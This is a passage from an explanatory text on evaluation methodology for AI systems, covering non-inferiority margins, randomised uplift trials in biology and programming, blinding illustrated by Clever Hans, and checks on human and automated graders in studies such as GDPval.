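The lower end is above −5, so the system passes. If it were really 5 points worse than the specialists, a result this good would occur about 1.3% of the time.

Suppose the evaluator had used only 100 cases and four specialists, and had found the same scores of 78% and 77%. The two parts of the standard error would double to 3 and 2 points, and the interval would run from about −8 to +6. The difference would still not be significant, but the system would fail the test because it could be 8 points worse than the specialists. With four specialists, the true interval would be even wider.

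The size of the study also affects how likely a good system is to pass. A system exactly as accurate as the specialists would pass the larger study about 79% of the time and the smaller one only 28% of the time, so failing the smaller study would be very weak evidence that a system is less accurate than they are.

A system can also pass while being significantly worse than the experts. If the interval ran from −4.5 to −0.5, the system would almost certainly be less accurate, but by less than the evaluator had decided to tolerate. Whether that counts as expert level depends on the margin, so the evaluator has to fix it in advance. Otherwise, an evaluator who saw an interval that ends at −6.2 could set the margin at 7 points to make the system pass.

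The margin also has to be small compared with the experts' lead over people or strategies without the skill. In the invented diagnostic test, a program that always named the most common disease would trail physicians by only 3 points, so with a margin of 5 points and enough cases it would pass as no worse than them. The evaluator can prevent this by requiring a rescaled score of at least 0.8, which means a system must keep 80% of the experts' lead. This allows a shortfall of 8 points when experts lead by 40, but only 0.6 when they lead by 3. A test with 400 cases is far too small to confirm that a system is within 0.6 points of the experts.

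## Random assignment: does the AI system lift novices to expert level?

An AI system that performs as well as specialists may still be of little help to the people who use it. Suppose a chatbot names the right illness for 90% of written patient descriptions, and members of the public use it to find out what is wrong with them. Perhaps 60% of them mention the symptoms that matter. The chatbot gives 90% of those people the right answer, and 70% of the people who receive it pick it out from the other suggestions. This means 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.7, or 38%, identify their illness correctly. If 35% of people using a search engine do so, the chatbot's uplift is three percentage points.

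People can also do better with a system than the system does alone, for example by checking its answers or comparing several models. To measure what people achieve with a system, an evaluator therefore has to test them while they use it.

The evaluator has to decide at random who works with the AI system and who works without it. The people without it form the control arm. Comparing people who already use AI with people who don't isn't enough, because the users may be younger, more curious or better at the task to begin with.

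### Four groups

A trial with only two arms measures uplift but can't show whether it brings novices to expert level. To show that, the evaluator must give the same test to four groups: novices without AI, novices with AI, experts without AI, and the AI system alone.

| Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Novices with AI and novices without it | Uplift |
| Experts without AI and novices without it | Whether the task requires expertise |
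| Novices with AI and experts without it | Whether AI lifts novices to expert level |
| Novices with AI and the AI system alone | Whether the novices add to the system's performance or lose part of it |

Random assignment protects only the uplift comparison, because researchers cannot randomly assign people to be expert virologists. Differences in time, pay and motivation could still bias every comparison with the experts.

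Zhang had all four groups for SecureBio's Human Pathogen Capabilities Test.

| Group | Average score |
|---|---|
| Novices without language models | 10.4% |
| Experts without language models | 31.0% |
| Novices with language models | 41.3% |
| Language models alone, on average | 41.1% |

The experts scored three times as high as the unaided novices, so the test seems to require expertise. Access to language models raised the novices' score by 31 points, which put them 10 points above the experts, or at 1.5 on the rescaled score.

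The novices with language models also scored almost exactly the same as the models did alone. Someone who copied an average model's answers without reading the questions would have done equally well. The result is good evidence that novices with these models can produce answers at about expert level on this test, but not that they learned any virology.

On other tests, novices using the models scored well below the models alone. On a test of molecular biology, the models alone scored 49.2%, the experts 32.5% and the novices with models 25.3%. The models therefore outscored the experts but did not lift novices to the experts' level. Zhang suggests that the novices may have relied on the models too little. Most of them tried to verify the models' answers, and people who cannot judge an answer may well replace a right one with a wrong one.

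On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, novices with models did better than the best model alone, by contrast, scoring 27.8% against 21.1%. Zhang takes this as a sign that going back and forth with a model is especially valuable on open-ended questions. That may be true, but the novices worked on only 18 of the exam's questions, and Zhang stopped collecting data on it early because a few participants had found questions from it online.

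### Risk ratios and odds ratios

Researchers often report uplift as a ratio, and two different ratios are in common use. If p₀ is the share of the control arm that succeeds and p₁ the share of the AI arm, then

risk ratio = p₁ / p₀

odds ratio = [p₁ / (1 − p₁)] / [p₀ / (1 − p₀)]

"Risk" comes from medicine, where the outcome is usually an illness, but here it means the probability of success. The odds are the number of successes divided by the number of failures, so if 20 people out of 100 succeed, the odds are 20/80, or 0.25.

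The two ratios are almost equal when success is rare and very different when it is common.

| Success without AI | Success with AI | Risk ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 5% | 17% | 3.4 | 3.9 |
| 10.4% | 41.3% | 4.0 | 6.1 |
| 50% | 80% | 1.6 | 4.0 |

Most readers understand "four times as accurate" as a risk ratio. The odds ratio in the last row is 4.0, but no group can be more than twice as accurate as one that gets half the questions right.

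Zhang's headline result, that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as the controls, is an odds ratio, with a confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87. Zhang also reports that accuracy rose from approximately 5% to over 17%, a risk ratio of about 3.4, or slightly more before rounding. If the controls' accuracy was 5%, the confidence interval corresponds to risk ratios between about 2.4 and 5.3. The uplift is still large, but "about three and a half times as accurate" describes it better.

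Even a risk ratio can mislead when the control arm scores close to chance. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% without language models and 27.7% with them, a risk ratio of 5.4. On the pathogen test, the risk ratio was lower, at 4.0, but the gain was larger, at 31 percentage points compared with 23. A trial report should therefore give the percentage scored by each arm, so that readers can calculate whichever measure they need.

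### How good was the comparison with experts?

The novices in Zhang's study who answered the pathogen questions weren't randomly assigned. They were ten people with backgrounds such as English, film and psychology, and they alternated between working with and without language models from one task to the next. (Another 47 people, who had technical backgrounds, worked on long programming tasks, and Zhang did assign them at random.)

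Alternating between questions with and without AI makes each participant their own control, so a talented participant raises both scores. But it also makes the condition predictable, and participants who know the next question comes without AI may put less effort into it. They may also use what they learned from a model on a later question without AI, which would make the uplift look smaller than it is. Tossing a coin before each question would have kept each participant as their own control and made the condition unpredictable, but it would not have prevented this carryover.

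These faults are unlikely to explain a rise from 10.4% to 41.3%. The pathogen test had 40 questions with two participants for each, so there were probably about 40 answers in each condition. This gives a rough 95% interval of 13 to 49 points for the 31-point gap. The interval would be wider if it allowed for the chance that a different ten people would have used the models better or worse.

The lead over the experts is much less secure. The novices' 41.3% is based on about 40 answers, so its margin of error is 15 points either way. The experts' 31.0% lies within that margin, even before allowing for any uncertainty in the experts' score. But novices with models outscored experts on three of the four tests that had an expert baseline, which is some evidence that the lead is real.

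The time limits also favoured the novices, who had up to an hour and a half for each pathogen question, while the experts had 15 to 30 minutes. The experts might have scored well above 31.0% with as much time as the novices. The uplift isn't affected, because both groups of novices had the same limit.

The novices had to record their best answer every 30 minutes, so an evaluator could check this with little extra work by comparing their answers after half an hour with the experts' final ones. Zhang reports that the scores of novices with models rose over time on this test, so their lead at 30 minutes was probably smaller than 10 points.

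One programming task produced no uplift. On a long virology problem, the controls scored 58.2% and the participants with language models scored 53.4%, but the difference was not statistically significant. Zhang had given everyone the published paper behind the problem, and suspects that this reduced how much the models could help. If so, uplift depends on what materials the controls have as well as on how good the models are. A trial that gives its controls an excellent textbook may find little uplift from a system that would help people a great deal without one.

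### Eight weeks in a laboratory

All of Zhang's tasks took place on a computer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether language models also help novices with practical work in a laboratory. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had very little laboratory experience. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete five tasks, which together modelled the main steps of producing a virus but used harmless materials.

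The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading language models of mid-2025. Everyone first had four hours of training in using language models, so the two arms differed only in access. An independent statistician made the assignments with a program based on public random numbers, so the staff could not steer promising participants into either arm. The assessors did not know which arm each result came from.

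Random assignment can still leave differences between groups. In this trial, 12 people in the AI arm and three in the internet arm had a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification. Hong and colleagues recorded dozens of characteristics, so a few such differences are likely, and the confidence interval allows for them.

The preregistered main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. In the AI arm, 4 of 77 people did (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet arm (6.6%). The risk ratio is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the data are compatible with language models cutting the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubling it.

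The results for the separate tasks were a little more favourable to the models. The AI arm had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks, and the largest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without. That gap just missed statistical significance overall but reached it among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions. The subgroup result is weaker evidence because people decide whether to keep coming after they know which arm they are in, so those who stay in the two arms may no longer be comparable. For their main analysis, Hong and colleagues therefore counted everyone they had assigned and treated the 25 people who left or missed too many sessions as not having completed the tasks.

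After seeing the results, they also combined the data from all five tasks in a statistical model that assumes AI has similar effects on different tasks, so the data from each task help estimate the effect on the others. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If the model's assumptions are right, there is a 95% probability that the true value lies in that range. On this estimate, a modest benefit is more likely than none, and a tripling is very unlikely.

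The trial had no expert group, so it can't directly show how far the participants were from expert level. But if trained laboratory scientists would usually complete the core tasks in eight weeks, as seems likely, language models did not bring many of these novices close to that level.

### How many participants a trial needs

The interval around 0.79 is wide because few people succeeded. A 6.6% success rate without AI means five of 76 people completed the tasks. If AI doubled the rate, about ten people in the other arm would succeed. But an average of five successes will often turn out as three or seven in a single trial, and an average of ten as seven or thirteen, so the two arms could easily end up level. Even ten successes against five would not have been statistically significant.

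The probability that a trial will detect an effect of a given size is its power. For a comparison of two success rates, the number of people needed in each arm is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

The 1.96 comes from the usual two-sided significance test at 5%, and the 0.84 from requiring 80% power. For a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%, the sum in square brackets is 0.176 and the squared difference is 0.00436. Dividing the sum by the squared difference gives about 40, and multiplying that by 7.84 gives the sample size needed to detect the doubling, roughly 320 people per arm. This is more than four times as many as Hong and colleagues had.

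The rarer success is, the more people it takes to detect a doubling:

| Success without AI | Success with AI | People needed in each arm |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | about 2,300 |
| 6.6% | 13.2% | about 320 |
| 20% | 40% | about 80 |
| 40% | 80% | about 20 |

Hong and colleagues had done this calculation before the trial, but with much higher success rates. Their pilot work suggested that 18.8% would complete the core tasks without AI and 40.4% with it, and that about 75 people per arm would give 90% power to detect that difference on a one-sided test. Subject experts and skilled forecasters expected 12% and 27%, which was also too optimistic. Using the internet arm's actual success rate, Hong and colleagues calculated that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2.

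A larger trial is expensive when each participant needs eight weeks of laboratory time, but researchers can also measure partial progress, which is more common than complete success. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and recorded how far each person got. At 21 of the steps, more people in the AI arm than in the other arm had got that far. Their model gave a probability of between 81% and 96%, depending on the task, that AI helped people to progress. This measure uses information from nearly everybody, whereas the main outcome depends on nine people. However, partial progress matters mainly if people who didn't finish could have done so with a little more time.

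A larger pilot would also have helped. If only one novice in fifteen succeeds, the researchers can make the tasks easier or the trial longer before they recruit everybody.

### Why written tests and laboratory work can disagree

Zhang found that language models more than tripled novices' accuracy, while Hong and colleagues estimated an improvement of about 40%. Both studies used models from around the middle of 2025, so better models probably don't explain the difference. Chance is a possible but weak explanation, because the intervals barely overlap. The interval for Zhang's risk ratio starts at about 2.4, and the one for the pooled laboratory estimate ends at 2.62.

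Part of the difference comes from how well people did without AI. Of the people without AI, 55.3% succeeded in growing cells, so the risk ratio would have been only 1.8 even if everybody in the AI arm had succeeded. On the written tests, most scores without AI were low enough to allow a large ratio.

The main reason is probably that a language model can supply everything a written test requires. A novice can paste in the question and copy out the answer, and about 80% of Zhang's participants with AI asked a model for a direct answer at some point. In a laboratory, the novice still has to carry out the procedure by hand, notice when something looks wrong and work out why. Participants in both arms of Hong and colleagues' study named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model, perhaps because a manual skill is easier to learn by watching somebody do it.

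Test questions also give the model information that a novice might leave out, because experts write them with the right technical terms and all the relevant details. A novice in a laboratory has to notice what matters, describe it to the model and then judge the reply. In the AI arm, 40% of people never uploaded a picture of their work. On one task, the models often gave wrong details, and the AI arm ordered its first materials sooner than the internet arm but was no more likely to order the right ones.

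Poor use of the models may explain some of the gap, in which case people with more practice would benefit more. But the people who used the models most did no better at growing cells than those who used them least. That comparison was not randomised, so people who were struggling may have asked the models more questions, which would hide a benefit.

Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. Models have improved since mid-2025, and people have had more time to learn to use them. Their trial is more useful as evidence that a high score on a written biology test can greatly overstate how much a model helps a beginner with practical work.

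### Control participants who use AI anyway

A trial measures uplift correctly only if the control arm does not use AI. Suppose 10% of people succeed without AI and 40% with it, and a fifth of the control arm secretly uses it. The control arm's success rate is then 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 40%, or 16%. The measured gain falls from 30 percentage points to 24, and the risk ratio from 4.0 to 2.5. Unauthorised use makes a helpful system look less helpful, and it distorts the risk ratio most when success without AI is rare.

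Researchers can prevent unauthorized AI use, detect it or ask participants about it. Hong and colleagues blocked language models on participants' devices and on the network, including the AI summaries in search engines. In a final survey, 4 of the 76 people in the internet arm admitted using AI occasionally, and others may have used it without admitting it. The conclusions were the same without those four people, but removing them can introduce bias, since people who break the rules may be the ones struggling. It makes sense to report the result for everyone first, then the result without the rule-breakers as a check.

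Zhang's precautions were weaker. The study's platform recorded all use of its language models, but Zhang could not rule out that controls used other models elsewhere. Most participants in the written tasks worked on site for an hourly wage that did not depend on their scores, so they had little reason to cheat. If some controls did cheat, the true uplift was larger than the measured one.

Screen recordings are a stricter check. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, found forbidden AI use in 3 of 54 recordings. In 16.4% of the recorded tasks where AI was allowed, developers didn't use it. The trial therefore measured the effect of being allowed to use AI, which may be smaller than the effect of using it.

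### What happens when experts get the AI system

The four-group design leaves out experts with AI. Becker and colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared experts with and without AI and found that those with it did worse.

Researchers recruited 16 experienced programmers who maintained large public software projects and had worked on them for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as errors to fix, and the researchers randomly decided for each task whether the programmer could use AI. Tasks where AI was allowed took 19% longer (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39%).

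The programmers thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. Before starting, they expected it to shorten the tasks by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had shortened them by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of almost 40%. If Becker and colleagues had relied on a survey instead of a control arm, they would have reported a substantial uplift.

Impressions were also unreliable in the laboratory trial. Over the eight weeks, the people with language models came to think the models helped them less, while the people without them became more convinced that the models would have helped.

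*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023) describes an earlier experiment that randomly assigned people rather than tasks. In 2022, the experiment split 95 professional programmers into two groups and gave both the same standard task. Becker and colleagues report that the group with AI was 56% faster. They point out that the task, a very basic web server, was unlike most programming work and probably resembled much of what the model had seen in training.

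A standard task makes it easy to compare people, but fast and slow programmers can end up in different groups by chance. When each programmer does some tasks with AI and some without, differences in skill largely cancel out and researchers can use real work, but they then have to adjust for differences in task difficulty. In Becker and colleagues' trial, the raw average time with AI was 34% longer, partly because the tasks done with AI happened to be slightly harder. The researchers could tell because, before the random draw, the programmers had estimated how long each task would take. Adjusting for those estimates reduced the slowdown to 19%.

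The result applies to programmers who knew their projects extremely well and used AI tools from early 2025. Becker and colleagues found signs that this familiarity contributed to the slowdown, since an expert who already knows what to change gains little from a suggestion and still has to check it. They note that AI could well speed up programmers working on unfamiliar projects. A system can therefore greatly improve novices' performance and still slow down experts at the same kind of work.

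### When people refuse to work without AI

In August 2025, METR began a second trial with newer tools. It included 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that tasks took the original programmers 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the new programmers, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

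Neither result is statistically significant, and METR considers both unreliable because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI. AI would halve the time for three of them and make no difference to the other seven, so it would save 3 hours out of 20, or 15%. If she keeps those three tasks out of the trial because she would hate to do them by hand, the researchers will find no saving.

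Random assignment can't correct for this, because she makes her choice before the draw. The tasks with and without AI are still comparable, but they no longer represent her work. Other programmers made a choice after the draw, which is worse. Some were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If people abandon the hardest tasks when they can't use AI, the tasks they finish without it take less time on average, and AI looks less useful than it is.

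METR therefore thinks the true savings were probably larger than the estimates. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) goes further and says the new data suggest a material speed-up from recent models. The data alone are weak evidence for this, since both intervals are consistent with no effect, but the direction of the bias and METR's interviews with the programmers support it.

The problem will probably spread to other trials as more people depend on AI for their work. It affects novices too. Control participants who have hardly ever studied or solved a problem without a chatbot may do worse than novices did a few years ago, and their lack of practice at working alone would then inflate the measured uplift.

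METR is considering several new designs. Higher pay and a shorter trial could persuade more people to accept the restriction. Giving everybody fixed tasks would stop people from holding back the ones that AI does best, but those tasks might not resemble real work. METR could also assign each programmer to work with AI on every task or on none. Programmers would then have less reason to hold back particular tasks, but more of them might refuse to join. The trial would also need more people to detect the same effect.

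## Blind grading and hidden cues

Random assignment makes two groups comparable at the start of a trial, but it doesn't stop people from treating them differently afterwards. Someone who knows the answers may give them away to the person or AI system taking the test. A grader who knows which work came from an AI system may score it higher or lower for that reason. Blinding keeps participants, graders or analysts from knowing which group produced a result. More broadly, it also means keeping the answers from whoever asks the questions.

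### The horse that answered by tapping

In 1904, von Osten, a former mathematics teacher in Berlin, was exhibiting a horse called Hans that seemed to calculate, read, spell and identify musical notes. Hans answered by tapping a forefoot. He answered correctly even for strangers when von Osten was away, which made fraud seem unlikely. A commission of 13 men, including a circus manager, looked for tricks and found none.

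The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then tested Hans with questioners who knew the answer and with questioners who didn't. Pfungst (1911) explains in *Clever Hans* that he showed the horse numbered cards so that nobody present could see the number. For sums, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so only Hans could know both. They repeated each sum once the questioner knew the answer. Because the two conditions alternated, a tired or moody horse would have done badly in both.

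| Task | Questioner knew the answer | Questioner did not know |
|---|---|---|
| Reading numbers | 98% right (42 tests) | 8% right (49 tests) |
| Finding a written word | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Adding two numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |
| Counting balls | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

Hans was evidently getting the answers from the questioner. To find out how, Pfungst fitted the horse with large blinders. Hans got 89% of answers right when he could see the questioner and 6% when he couldn't.

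Pfungst noticed that questioners leaned forward slightly after asking a question, to watch the horse's foot, and that Hans then began to tap. When Hans reached the right number, they raised their heads very slightly without realising it, and he stopped. Pfungst confirmed this by making the movements on purpose. He asked Hans for 13 but stayed bent forward until he had counted 20 taps, and Hans tapped 20 times.

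The commission's search for tricks could not have established whether the horse Clever Hans was answering questions himself, because the questioners were honest. Using a questioner who didn't know the answers was also not enough if someone else present did. When Pfungst asked on which weekday certain dates fell, Hans got 4 of 14 right, and his keeper, who was standing nearby, knew those four answers.

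When Hans wore an earlier, smaller pair of blinders, Pfungst could not tell whether he had seen the questioner in 39 of 108 trials. Hans got 72% of those right, but only 24% of the 25 trials in which he clearly hadn't seen the questioner. Anyone who counted the unclear trials as "not seen" would have found 53% accuracy without visual cues and concluded that Hans didn't need them.

A person who tests a chatbot can give away answers through follow-up questions. For example, a model that knows nothing might get 50 out of 100 yes/no questions right. If the tester asks "Are you sure?" only after wrong answers, and the model changes its answer each time, its score rises to 100. If the tester asks after every answer, the model also changes its right answers and stays at 50. Evaluators can prevent this by fixing all follow-up questions in advance or by using a tester who doesn't know the answers.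 Cues about identity also matter, so the coding agent in *TasteVal* had no information about whether a human or a model was directing it.

### Blinding when there is no placebo

Unlike a drug trial, a chatbot trial can't give its control group a placebo, because people know whether they are using a chatbot.

| Who is blind | What this prevents | Is it possible in a chatbot trial? |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Expectations that change how hard people try | Not if the control arm has no chatbot |
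| Staff who supervise participants | Extra help or encouragement for one arm | Only partly, since they may see the screens |
| Graders | Higher or lower marks because of the source | Usually, if the work contains no traces of the chatbot |
| Analysts | Choosing the analysis that gives the expected result | Yes |

Researchers could give both arms of a trial the same chatbot interface but run it on a strong model in one arm and a weak model in the other. Participants would not know which model they had, although some might guess from the quality of the answers. However, this design would measure the strong model's advantage over the weak one, not the uplift from having AI at all. If the weak model gave harmful advice, the strong one would look more useful than it is.

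When participants can't be blinded, it helps to choose an outcome that requires little judgment, such as whether cells grew, and to blind the assessors, as Hong and colleagues did in their laboratory trial. Researchers can also record how long people in each arm worked, which would show whether the control arm gave up early.

Analysts are the easiest to blind. A colleague replaces the names of the arms with A and B, and the analyst decides how to treat unfinished work and extreme results before learning which is which. The colleague also has to remove anything else that would identify the arms, such as a column for the number of messages sent to the chatbot.

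### Professionals who grade unlabelled work

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) compares AI models with professionals on office work and relies mainly on blind graders. It covers 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, in fields such as law, nursing and real estate. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience created the tasks from their own work.

Other professionals from the same occupation graded the work on a subset of 220 tasks. Each grader saw the request, any reference files and two or more unlabeled pieces of work, then ranked the pieces. A comparison took more than an hour on average. Every model attempted each task three times and three people graded each attempt, giving 1,980 comparisons per model.

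The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons with the human professionals. Because ties count in the model's favour, a model as good as the professionals would score above 50% if any comparisons were tied. If 20% were tied, for example, each side would win 40%, and the model's figure would be 60%.

The figure also doesn't distinguish narrow losses from disastrous ones. Patwardhan and colleagues asked more experts to review tasks that GPT-5 had lost. In about 29% of their ratings, these experts judged its work bad or catastrophic (catastrophic in roughly 3%), but in 23% they thought GPT-5 should have won.

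Patwardhan and colleagues scored each verdict as 1 for the model, 0 for the human and 0.5 for a tie, and defined agreement as one minus the difference between two graders' scores. Human graders showed modest agreement, averaging 71%. Two graders tossing coins would average 50%, so 71% is less than halfway from chance to perfect agreement.

Disagreement matters because random mistakes pull every result towards 50%. Suppose each comparison has one right verdict, there are no ties, and each grader misses the verdict independently with the same probability. Agreement of 71% then means that each grader is wrong about 18% of the time. A model whose work is really better in 30% of comparisons would win

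0.30 × 0.82 + 0.70 × 0.18, or about 37%.

A win rate near 50% is convincing evidence that an AI system matches professionals only if the graders can reliably tell good work from bad. If they chose at random, the system would also win about half the comparisons. Some disagreement between graders is legitimate, since two good lawyers may prefer different letters.

More recent models score far above 50%. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* lists win-or-tie rates of 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 83.0% for GPT-5.4, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These figures can be compared with those from 2025 only if the grading stayed the same. Random grading mistakes alone can't explain such high scores, but a preference among graders for the way AI systems present their work could contribute.

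Some later results based on GDPval compare models only with each other, so they don't show how a model compares with a professional. The testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 Elo points below GPT-5.6 Sol on the company's own version of GDPval. Elo is a rating scale from chess, and a 45-point deficit means winning about 44% of direct comparisons.

### When the style gives the author away

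Removing the labels may not be enough to blind graders. Patwardhan and colleagues deleted model names from filenames but left the style and content alone, and they acknowledge that graders may have recognised some models. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Length and layout can be just as revealing if one side's reports are always longer or full of bullet points.

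An evaluator can test whether the blinding worked by asking graders, after they have ranked a pair, which piece they think came from an AI system. Graders who are guessing would be right about half the time. With 200 pairs, guessing would produce 113 or more right answers less than 5% of the time, so a score that high suggests that the blinding has failed.

Graders can guess correctly which piece came from the AI system without being biased. They may rank the work fairly and then assume that the worse piece is the AI's, which would make their guesses right whenever the AI's work really was worse. A more direct test of bias is to label the work and randomly assign half the graders to see the true labels and half to see them swapped. If the labels make no difference, the AI system will win equally often in both halves. The evaluator has to tell the graders about the deception afterwards.

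The evaluator could also put all the work into one template with a maximum length. This hides the author better, but it removes differences that a client might care about. Patwardhan and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on formatting and slide layout, and GPT-5 on accuracy. When they prompted GPT-5 to check its files carefully, fix the layout and avoid wordiness, its win rate rose by five percentage points. It seems best to grade the work with and without the template and report how much of the result depends on presentation.

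### Whether the graders have to be experts

Lay graders are cheaper and easier to find than experts, but they can reach the opposite conclusion. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) compares the judgements of 28 readers trained in a Master of Fine Arts (MFA) writing programme with those of 516 college-educated general readers. Both groups chose between excerpts by human writers and by AI models, for writing quality and for faithfulness to a particular author's style. The following odds ratios are for models given only a prompt. A ratio below 1 favours the human writers, and one above 1 favours the AI.

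| | MFA-trained readers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Quality: odds ratio (95% interval) | 0.13 (0.06–0.28) | 1.82 (1.53–2.15) |
| Style: odds ratio (95% interval) | 0.16 (0.08–0.29) | 1.06 (0.90–1.25) |
| Agreement on quality (kappa) | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| Agreement on style (kappa) | 0.58 | 0.10 |

The trained readers strongly preferred the human writers for both quality and style. General readers mildly preferred the AI for quality, choosing its excerpts in 50% to 62% of comparisons, depending on the model. They had no clear preference on style.

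Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. General readers hardly agreed with one another. Their odds ratio of 1.06 for style might therefore mean that the AI imitated the authors as well as the human writers did, or that general readers couldn't judge the imitation. The trained readers' results point to the second explanation.

The choice of graders depends on the claim. A publisher who wants to know what the public enjoys should ask the public. But testing whether a model writes as well as trained writers requires graders who can recognise good writing, and the low agreement among general readers is a reason to doubt that these readers can do so.

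Expert graders pose a separate problem because they may be better at recognising AI text. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), a follow-up study, found that experts preferred the human version for quality in 82.7% of 150 comparisons when the AI had only a prompt. When the AI had been further trained on a particular author's books, they preferred the human version in about 38% of 90 comparisons. Lay readers' preference for the human version fell much less, from about 44% to 31%.

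*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* suggests that the training may have removed clichés, awkward phrases and ornate language that experts had used to spot AI text. The experts were right to mark the text down if these habits made it worse, but if the habits mainly revealed that AI had written it, some of the original 82.7% preference for human writing may have been prejudice against AI. Asking the experts to guess the source, or swapping the labels, would help distinguish prejudice from judgments of quality.

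### Checks on an automated grader

A language model that does the grading needs at least three checks.

Patwardhan and colleagues trained an automated grader for GDPval. It agreed with human experts, who graded blind, 66% of the time, while two humans agreed with each other 71% of the time. Coin tosses would produce 50% agreement, so the grader's margin over chance was about three-quarters of the humans' (16 percentage points against 21).

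The average also hides a bias in the GDPval grader, which is based on GPT-5 and agreed less well with the experts when it graded capable OpenAI models. Patwardhan and colleagues note that models often favour their own answers. An evaluator should therefore calculate agreement separately for each model being graded. Technical faults can also favour one side. The grader lacked some of the fonts in the human professionals' files, so those files sometimes rendered differently than they would on a normal computer.

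If a grader always prefers the piece shown first and the evaluator alternates the positions, every model will get a 50% win rate. Each model will then appear to equal the experts, even though the grader ignored the quality of the work. It is better to show the grader every pair in both orders. If the grader picks the same piece both times in 70 of 100 pairs, the evaluator can count those 70 as verdicts and the other 30 as ties, and report the number of ties.

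An evaluator can test a grader with deliberately wrong answers, for example by changing an important total in a professional's spreadsheet and asking the grader to choose between the original and the altered copy. A grader that picks the original in only 32 of 50 pairs does better than guessing but misses more than a third of serious errors. The errors should range from obvious to subtle, and the test should include empty and generic replies, because automated graders have accepted replies that were the same for every question and answered none of them. Human graders should take the same test.

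*Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a study of the economic value that AI systems produce per unit of energy, uses an automated grader on GDPval tasks. It hides who wrote each answer and balances the positions in which the answers appear. In a consistency check of three language models from different companies, each pair agreed in 72.3% to 77.2% of cases. This makes it less likely that the results depend on one model's quirks. But all three could share a mistake, such as a preference for AI-written text, that only a comparison with human experts grading blind could reveal.

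### Authors who judged an AI's answer to their own question

Sometimes the people best qualified to grade the work can't grade it blind. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was whether a language model's personality can be broken down into separate traits and controlled. The other was how to detect when a model that works with tables of data has become less accurate on new data.

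AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing power to answer each question and write a paper. An author of each original paper then reviewed the agent's version as if it had been submitted to the conference, on a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). The agents' paper on personality scored 2 and their paper on tables scored 1.

The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. They were also co-authors of the study, had spent months on the same questions, and might have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some members of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly without human help. All of these could have biased the scores downward, in the same direction as the result.

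Only a large bias could have changed the verdict. If it had lowered each score by a full point, the unbiased scores would have been 3 and 2, still in the lower half of the scale. Several faults also don't depend on the reviewer's opinion or on who wrote the paper. Both papers exceeded the conference's page limit, which would have led to rejection without review. One agent tried six signals, found that none worked well, and concluded, without enough evidence, that no useful signal existed.

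AI reviewers that saw the drafts raised many of the same criticisms. The agents' own reviewing program never recommended acceptance, although one outside tool did for early drafts. The program's verdicts are weaker support than they seem, because a program that rejects everything would also never recommend acceptance. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that two bad papers can't show whether the AI reviewers recognise quality. Testing that would also require good papers, just as testing a grader requires deliberately wrong answers.

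Ordinary blind review would have had other weaknesses. Kirgis and colleagues point out that when NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, in 2014 and 2021, they disagreed on about a quarter of decisions. Conference reviewers may also know little about the exact question, whereas the original authors could judge in detail whether the agent had made progress.

The study is therefore good evidence that these two papers were poor, but it can't measure small differences in quality. It also can't show that human experts would have done better, because nobody gave a human researcher the same question and six days to answer it. Kirgis and colleagues could address both problems by asking researchers from other groups to attempt the same task, putting all the papers into the same format, removing the names and having the original authors grade them. The graders might still prefer their own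 approach, but this would affect the human and AI papers alike.

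## Repeated trials: can the performance be reproduced?

A grader who doesn't know who produced a piece of work may still mark it differently on another day, and a physician who reads the same X-ray twice may reach two different diagnoses. An evaluator therefore has to repeat the trial to find out whether a person or an AI system can reproduce a good result.

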